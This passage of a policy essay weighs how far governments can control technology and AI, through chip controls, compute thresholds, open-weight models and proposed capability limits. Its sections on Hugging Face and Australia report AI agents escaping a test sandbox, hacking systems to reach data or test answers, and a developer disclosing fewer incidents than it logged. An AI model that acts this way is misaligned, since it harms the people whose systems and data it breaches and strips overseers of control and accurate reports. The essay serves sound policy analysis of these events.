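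The figure is a share of the companies that cite the Act, so it depends on how many foreign companies were in the sample. If 2,400 of the 3,000 companies were foreign, and 150 foreign and 150 European companies cited the Act, then 25% of the European companies would have cited it, but only about 6% of the foreign ones.

Many of the foreign companies also sell in Europe, so the AI Act binds them directly. Their mentions of the Act may not reflect any change in conduct, because companies may cite a law to warn investors about a possible cost or to say that they are still working out what to do. The article itself acknowledges that "influence is not the same as impact". To find out whether the Act has changed conduct outside Europe, researchers would have to compare the products a company offers in different countries, as they did with website trackers under the GDPR.

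### American states against Washington

The US Congress has passed no general AI law like the EU's, but some states have passed their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York passed a similar law.

The Trump administration and many AI companies want one national standard instead of separate state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one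 puts pressure on states mainly through the cost of lawsuits and the threat of losing funds.

Attorneys general from both parties have also used much older laws. On 1 June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general announced what his office called the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI, over alleged harm to children and other users (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit over an attack in July.

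### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a task with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached five customer datasets. California alleges that some 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

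OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from the victim, Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. For a time, Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI did, and the state did not know about it.

Bonta's office later opened an investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone (2026), in *California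 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California's new AI law probably did little to help the state's suit. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The EU's law largely exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet released. Bonta relied instead on California's general ban on unfair business practices and its public nuisance rules, so a federal law that overrode only state AI laws might not have stopped the suit.

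The penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. For 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. More importantly, the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and to make the company give up any profits from the conduct.

So far California has obtained some information, including the figure of 80, but not the full account it demanded. OpenAI has tightened its test environments and added monitoring, but it announced those steps in August, before the investigation, so they did not result from it. An order against a company headquartered in San Francisco would affect its work everywhere. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR told Congress that many leading companies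 rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A regulator could therefore obtain all of a company's records and still miss incidents that the monitoring failed to catch.

### Australia's three-month wait

The Australian government took 92 days to learn that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

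Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI has said it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

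OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip address run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message a day and a half later and spent the next few days confirming the weakness. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until 19 September.

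The government then ordered a quick review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans a dedicated AI regulator and new laws in 2027. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents the reporting duty as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also suggested options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. No company has yet had to do anything, so compliance and effect cannot yet be measured.

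A duty to report within a few days would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. The last nine days passed inside the government.

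## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments had the most leverage where they could give orders to a business with a lot to lose, and where the people affected could not quickly find a replacement or did not care to look for one. However, no single condition separates the successes from the failures. The table gives rough results for 18 attempts and leaves out laws too new to judge, such as the EU's AI Act.

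| Government and target | Source of leverage | Compliance | Effect | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: Nazi items on Yahoo | Market access | Partial | Small, since eBay had far more | Worldwide | At least five years |
| United States: encryption exports | Companies on its own soil | High among large companies, low among individuals | Probably a delay of about five years in some products | Weaker products abroad and at home | Mostly dropped in 2000 |
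| EU: personal data | Market access, assets in Europe | Partial but rising | About half as many trackers for Europeans | Small, and soon faded | In force, with looser rules proposed |
| EU states and Britain: Clearview AI | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | None | Nothing to last |
| Netherlands, under American pressure: EUV machines for China | Chokepoint | Complete | Less advanced Chinese chips | China | Since 2019 |
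| United States: AI chips for China | Chokepoint | High at Nvidia, low among smugglers | A shortage in China, partly for other reasons | Malaysia and Singapore help to enforce | Washington keeps changing the rules |
| China: rare earths | Chokepoint | Exports fell sharply | American concessions on chips | Car factories in America and Europe | Wider rules suspended for a year |
| EU: large platforms | Market access, European subsidiaries | Partial and slow | Little evidence | Almost none | Cases continue despite American pressure |
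| Britain: Apple's encrypted backups | Market access | Apparently high | Unknown | None visible | Lawsuit pending |
| Canada: payment for news | Market access | Google paid, Meta removed news | C$100 million a year, but less news on social media | None | Under negotiation |
| Australia: minimum age of 16 | Market access | Partial | Fewer accounts, almost as much use | Other countries are copying it | Court challenge pending |
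| Brazil: X | Internet providers, frozen accounts | High after the block | X met the court's terms | None | Not measured |
| Russia: Telegram, 2018–2020 | Internet providers | Poor | None visible | None | Dropped after two years |
| Russia: messaging apps since 2025 | Internet providers, phone sellers | High | Tens of millions of users on MAX | None | Too early to tell |
| China: foreign websites | Internet providers | High | Few people read foreign news | None | Since 2003 |
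| Italy: ChatGPT | Market access | Mostly | Unclear | Changes across Europe and a few beyond | A court annulled the later fine |
| Italy: DeepSeek | Almost none | Low | Small, since the website still worked | None | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| China: chatbots | Companies on its own soil | High among large companies | Different answers on politics | Some, through published models | Since 2023 |

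Few of these rules changed much abroad, apart from those that used a chokepoint. Yahoo banned Nazi items everywhere after telling the French court that it could not identify which visitors were French. Companies can now easily look up a visitor's country, so X changed its label only in Europe, Apple withdrew its encryption setting only in Britain, and Meta removed news only in Canada. Better location technology has helped governments enforce their rules at home and helped companies avoid applying them elsewhere.

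### Objects, services and files

Physical goods should be the easiest to control, because somebody has to carry them across a border. But AI chips are harder to control than ASML's EUV machines, because a smuggler can hide a server much more easily than a machine that needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, up from 169,000 in 2024. Tighter rules probably contributed to the rise by making smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, when Washington was also restricting Nvidia's weaker H20.

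The owner of a hosted service can switch it off for a whole country, as OpenAI did in Italy. This helps a government only if the owner is willing to comply, and DeepSeek's website stayed online in Italy. A file that can be copied may have no owner to ask, and the American government never got back the copies of Zimmermann's PGP that had spread abroad. Still, the export limit affected millions of people who could have downloaded PGP but used whatever came with their browser.

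### Suppliers and substitutes

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, while researchers in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated that count and argues that the original showed export controls did nothing to make encryption less available. That may be right, but the controls could still delay use, because few foreign companies built encryption into the software that people already had. Having only one supplier doesn't help a government that cannot enforce its rules against that supplier, as European regulators found with Clearview.

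Substitution takes longest in chipmaking. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and it expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least then. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much work as Huawei's best chip of 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times next year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But a partial substitute arrived much sooner, with SMIC selling 7-nanometre chips made on older machines three years after the Dutch cancelled the EUV licence.

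Controls can apparently hold even when substitutes are easy to get. VPNs are cheap in China, yet few people buy them to get around the internet filter, whereas many Russians turned to them to keep using Telegram. How long substitution takes therefore depends on how much people want the substitute as well as on how hard it is to make.

### What the target stands to lose

Clearview had nothing in Europe and ignored about €100 million in fines. X had 22 million users in Brazil and gave in within six weeks. But Meta had about 25 million users in Canada and still refused to pay for news, because it could remove the news and keep the users.

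The size of the market matters less than how much a company would lose by refusing in the least damaging way available. In Brazil, X could refuse only by giving up the whole country. In Australia, withdrawing service from children isn't a useful way to refuse, but companies can check ages badly, and the maximum fine is trivial for a company of Meta's size. A government can strengthen its position by raising the fine, as Australia proposes, or by writing the rule so that a partial withdrawal does what the government wants.

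### Allies and protectors

Export controls depend on allies because buyers can turn to suppliers in other countries. In June 2000 the EU announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States. This put American companies at a disadvantage under the new American rules, so in July the Clinton administration dropped its licence requirement for the same group of countries, as Diffie and Landau describe. Similarly, the Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion machines about eleven months after the American controls of October 2022 and did not extend its rules to more equipment until September 2024, and Chinese factories used the delay to stock up.

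Governments need allies much less for rules about what happens inside their own countries, and Brazil blocked X without any. Allies also add little if none of them has leverage over the target, as when five countries fined Clearview to almost no effect.

A more powerful government can protect a company from another government's rules. Britain seems to have narrowed its order to Apple because of American objections, and the US Justice Department has asked to support X in its appeal against the EU's €120 million fine. In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, a record €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It had fined Temu, also Chinese-owned, €200 million two months earlier. X's fine may have been smaller because of caution about Washington, but unsafe goods can also do more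 harm than X's misleading checkmark.

American protection has not stopped the Commission, and some American companies may not be able to count on it. Cook and Chan note that the Justice Department intervened in July to defend another of Musk's companies, xAI, in an American lawsuit over gas turbines. The department may be protecting Musk more than American companies in general. Peers (2026), a law professor, also finds in the summary *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies under the Act's strictest regime are not American.

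### Whether the government still wants the result

China has kept its internet filter for more than twenty years, while Washington has been much less consistent about AI chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that Washington's January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips to China. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, a million H200s would have about one and a half times the computing power of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Beijing's reluctance kept most of the chips allowed under the rule off the mainland.

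Persistence was not always necessary or sufficient for a government to get its way. France had collected no penalties from Yahoo by 2006, but the company kept the offending auctions off its site, perhaps because bringing them back would have gained it little. Russia tried for two years to block Telegram and failed.

### Could not, would not, or was stopped

The claim that states have lost their leverage combines three kinds of failure that have different causes and different remedies.

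Some governments tried to control a technology and could not. The United States could not recall PGP, and Russia's 2018 equipment could not block Telegram without breaking other sites. These cases come closest to what Barlow, Johnson and Post predicted. But Russia then bought better equipment, so such failures can be temporary.

Sometimes a government had the means to act and chose not to. Renting restricted chips to Chinese companies abroad was mostly legal until November 2026, when a new rule closed much of the gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that the delay partly reflected senior officials' priorities. A government's own laws may also limit it. Peers notes that under the Digital Services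 Act the EU can ban a platform only with a court involved and in extreme circumstances, essentially when the platform refuses to remove illegal content. The EU therefore could not simply copy what Brazil did to X.

In other cases, the obstacle was another state. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again partly because of Chinese limits on rare earth exports, and Britain narrowed its demand to Apple under American pressure. Such cases are poor evidence that states in general have lost control, because one government lost leverage to another. Clearview is a mixed case. European regulators cannot collect their fines, partly because American courts do not enforce foreign penalties.

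Inability and unwillingness are hard to tell apart, because governments often don't try things they expect to fail at and then describe this as a choice. The Clinton administration gave up most encryption controls after heavy lobbying, but also after open-source code had made them harder to enforce. The clearest test is what happens when a government becomes willing to act again. If the new rule on rented chips has little effect even with serious enforcement, the earlier inaction will look more like inability.

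### Drezner and the great powers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, which summarised his book *All Politics Is Global*, that rules work worldwide when, and only when, the governments with the largest markets agree on them. He counted two such great powers at the time, the United States and the EU. Companies adapt to the biggest markets, so smaller states can influence the negotiations but not the outcome. Whether the great powers agree depends largely on what new rules would cost their own industries, workers and consumers.

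Drezner tested this on four subjects: the internet, financial standards, genetically modified crops and drug patents. The United States and the European Union agreed on financial standards, which spread even though banks in poorer countries faced high costs. They disagreed about modified crops, and the rest of the world split between their two sets of rules. In 2001 campaigners won a public health exception to drug patents, but the United States later signed trade deals with stricter terms. The great powers agreed on the internet's technical management, which they left to a private body, ICANN. They did not agree on privacy and speech, and governments protected their own rules with "all of the tools of statecraft at their disposal".

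That prediction about privacy and speech has held up well, as the dispute over the Digital Services Act shows. The ban on EUV machines fits less well. China's market is now as large as a great power's and China opposes the ban, but the ban has worked because a single Dutch company makes the machines. The Netherlands also had far more influence over the related equipment controls than Drezner's theory allows a small state, so a chokepoint can give a state leverage that its market size does not. Australia's age limit is also a partial exception. Other governments began to copy it without any agreement between Washington and Brussels, but it has not become a global rule.

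Critics in 2007 objected that Drezner left too little room for anyone but states. Ann Florini wrote that he "badly overstates his case" but makes a useful point (Cato Unbound, 2007). The internet scholar Milton Mueller argued that the worldwide adoption of TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication rules, owed almost nothing to deliberate state policy (relayed in Cato Unbound's *Best of the Blogs*, 2007). He also noted that one of Drezner's two great powers, the EU, is not a state (Internet Governance Project, 2007). He accepted that governments still had the most influence, but thought this could change. A review published by the Carnegie Council called Drezner's two-power world "impermanent", and China's growth has proved the reviewer right.

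Drezner's theory is about global rules, but most of the governments in the table didn't need a global rule. Brazil wanted X to obey Brazilian courts, and Australia wanted to protect Australian children. Disagreement between great powers helps explain why such rules stay local, but local rules can still work.

### How much the comparison can support

Eighteen cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions. If each condition were either present or absent, there would be 2^7 = 128 combinations, and 18 cases could cover at most 18 of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. EUV machines are physical, come from one supplier, take decades to copy and fall under an ally's export law, so nobody can tell from this case which of these matters most.

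The cases are also not a random sample. They became known because somebody sued, leaked, protested or published data. Britain's notice to Apple, for example, was secret until it leaked. Other companies may have quietly obeyed similar orders, in which case the known cases make governments look weaker than they are. But governments may also avoid ordering what they expect companies to refuse, which would make them look stronger than they are. Most of the countries are also large or rich. A small, poor country would probably have less leverage over Meta than Canada did, but the table has no such case.

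The evidence on effect varies most in quality. Chen and Yang ran a randomised experiment on China's filter, but only with students. Researchers measured Australian children before and after the age limit but had no comparison group abroad. For encryption and AI chips, the estimates depend on guesses about what people would have bought without the controls, and a different guess could change several entries in the effect column. The compliance entries are mostly firmer because somebody could check what the company did.

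## Which parts of AI a state can control

A government can try to control AI through the chips and the data centres that house them, the companies that train the strongest models, the services that give customers access to those models, published copies of models, or the firms and people who use them. It has the most control over chips and large developers, and almost none over already published models. But the number of chips is a less reliable guide to a model's capability than it was a few years ago, and developers still decide most of what outsiders learn about their laboratories.

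| Part of AI | Closest earlier case | Where the likeness breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chipmaking machines sold to China | Smugglers can hide chips, and companies can rent them abroad |
| Companies that train the strongest models | Microsoft and Netscape under the encryption rules | Anyone could test a browser's encryption, but outsiders can't watch a model in training |
| Hosted services | X in Brazil | Chatbot users have no followers to lose, so they can switch more easily |
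| Published models | Zimmermann's PGP | PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest models need many expensive chips |
| Firms and people who use AI | Websites under the GDPR | Researchers could count trackers from outside, but a decision made with AI's help looks like any other |

Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek showed that a state's control over a hosted service depends largely on whether the owner wants to stay in the country. Blocking a chatbot annoys people less than blocking Telegram did, because they don't use it to talk to their friends. But they can also switch to another chatbot in minutes, including one whose owner ignores the government.

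Rules for users are mostly untested. Regulators can locate and oversee an employer that screens job applicants with AI, but the EU has postponed its main rules for such uses until December 2027. Governments have seldom tried to police individual users, though Brazil threatened to fine people who used a VPN to reach X.

### The case for governing through computing power

Data, algorithms and computing power all go into an AI model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through the last of these, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, whereas computing power has four properties that suit a regulator:

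- *Detectable.* Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.
- *Excludable.* A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip or switch off their access to a rented one.
- *Countable.* A government can count chips and the operations they perform, and can write a limit as a number.
- *Made by few.* Nvidia has rivals, and shipments of Google's own chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Google also relies on TSMC's factories, which rely on ASML's machines.

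Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing power towards useful work, and to enforce rules against reckless developers. They also warned that careless schemes could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small users alone.

An H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company.

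The market's rapid growth would also make a chip registry easier to set up. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). If Washington made sellers register every new chip, the registry would cover most of the world's AI computing power within about a year, without anyone tracing older chips.

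Counting chips without such records is difficult. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestically made chips and chips rented abroad. A second writer independently estimated how much computing power Chinese models would need and got nearly the same figure. Chips rented abroad account for about a million of the total, and are the least certain part of it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. A government could make them answer by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as ChinaTalk recommends.

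### Cheaper training, smaller models and rented chips

Rules based on computing power usually set a threshold of training operations, as the EU's AI Act does at 10^25. These thresholds rely on the assumption that more operations make a more capable model, but that link has weakened since 2024. Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. Until recently, they typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for everything that followed, according to Epoch AI. Around September 2024 researchers found better ways to use reinforcement learning, and OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

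Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the company's research blog as reported by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). California's AI law counts a model as a frontier model only above 10^26 operations, so it leaves out some of the most capable models. Anthropic wants rules to start at 10^25 (Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*). That would cover more of these models for now, but lawmakers may have to lower the threshold again if training methods improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of better methods, discovered with AI's help, could come as early as 2027 (Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

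Governments cannot control small AI models by monitoring data centres, because these models can run on personal devices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. That model does not need regulating, but a harmful model of the same size could run the same way.

Developers can also get round a threshold by renting chips or splitting up the work. The new US rule on rented chips starts at about 760 H100s. By the same arithmetic as before, a cluster just under that size could perform 10^25 operations in a little over a year, and twenty such clusters could perform 10^26 in a little over six months. The twenty would have to work as one, which is hard because chips in training normally exchange results constantly over very fast links. Engineers have developed methods that exchange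 results less often, but they are somewhat less efficient. The rule requires the sites to be added together, but officials first have to find out that they are connected.

These objections weaken thresholds for individual models more than they weaken leverage over companies. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still thinks that computing power may be the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments and serving customers as well as for training. Its ownership is also becoming more concentrated. The five largest American owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Washington could therefore still put great pressure on a developer by cutting off its chips, even if counting those chips revealed little about the developer's models. The owners are often not the developers, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier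 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the leading laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. A regulator would therefore also need to know who was renting what.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer can publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) as a file. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer can delete its own copy, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove the download page, but the copies on other people's machines remain, and anyone who has one can post it again. If researchers later discover that the model is good at something dangerous, the developer can't correct those copies. Users can also remove a model's safety guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

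Governments have one advantage with large AI models that they lacked with PGP, because the models need a lot of hardware to run. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 of them. Few people own that many, and most will use such a model through a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering it. But a determined group could rent the chips, and outsiders might not know what it was running.

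The best time to control a model is therefore before its release, and in practice only the developer's home government can do so. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would have missed most of the important models. The timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists four for the first eight months of 2026, all Chinese. The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models, since they need its approval to launch chatbots in China, but it has let them continue.

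Open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the strongest open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used a single index, but other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months, and Mozilla gets 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can complete.

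Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking, which probably worries governments more than general ability. Barry tested this for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Semafor reports that Britain's AI safety institute found a gap of four to seven months. These comparisons cover only public models. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, and Wissner-Gross cites an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones.

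If the pattern holds, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model has about three to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That may be enough time to repair the most exposed computer systems, but it's very little for making law, considering that Australia took three months just to learn of the Medicare breach.

### Limits on capability, and who could check them

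On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

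The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads an unfamiliar text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

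perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight. Lower perplexity is better, so under a limit a laboratory would promise not to go below a set value.

Loss has advantages for a regulator because it is a single number and models have not outgrown it, as they have many tests of ability. OpenAI published its scores although they help competitors see where it stands. Anthropic published its scores in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

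Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training methods in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. His last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

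Anthropic competes with OpenAI and relies heavily on the stage that the limit would leave unrestricted, yet it warns against pushing companies further toward that stage. Its objections also match OpenAI's figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that these figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

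Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses 800 tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. An inspector could solve this by measuring loss per byte of text and testing every model on the same secret passages.

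The harder problem is that a company close to the limit would want a bad score. An inspector would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, proof that the company was building on that version, and some way to tell whether its engineers had deliberately lowered the score. The state would need people inside the laboratory for all of this.

Kaplan would track loss along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what governments fear but harder to verify. In November, testers at the evaluation group METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

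METR also tried to judge how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes unusually good access, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A government inspector with legal powers could insist on seeing and keeping such evidence, though the public might never see it. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*), but it could withdraw this voluntary access.

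A state could verify a limit on computing power largely from records of chips and electricity, but it could verify a limit on a model's loss only with access to the laboratory. Even with good access, people might dispute whether a laboratory had kept to a limit on how much AI speeds up research.

### Competition between states

Sceptics also argue that even if states could control AI, each may refuse to slow its own companies for fear that a rival will get ahead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that proposed the limits, acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. That interest makes a government a poor judge of when its own companies should stop.

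American policy in the autumn of 2026 supports the sceptics. On 29 September the leaders of six large technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Star (2026) reported a few days later that President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

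People who are confident in state oversight argue that very few states have to act. The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers, and about 82% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in one of the two. An agreement between them would cover most of the developers and computing power that matter, and would meet Drezner's condition that the governments with the largest markets agree. Other countries could still make rules for services and users on their own territory.

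The confident side can also point out that competition has not prevented costly decisions. Washington's chip controls and Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s both hurt companies at home. Some companies are also asking for rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a five-part plan for AI legislation, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. It still had a new leading model on sale by early December.

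American companies could therefore probably pause briefly on their own without losing their lead. At the current pace, Chinese models would need about three to seven months to reach the level where the Americans stopped, perhaps longer if part of their progress depends on learning from American models. A longer pause would need China's cooperation. China has some reason to bargain, since Epoch AI estimates that the country is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions.

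Each government would then have to check on the other. Large data centres are relatively easy to check, since even a private group such as Epoch AI can estimate their capacity. It is much harder to tell from abroad what the chips inside are doing. Training methods also matter so much now that a large improvement in the models might not show up in an accurate count of chips. To check for such improvements, the governments would have to let foreign inspectors, or a body they both trusted, into AI laboratories, which even evaluators invited by Anthropic could describe only in part.
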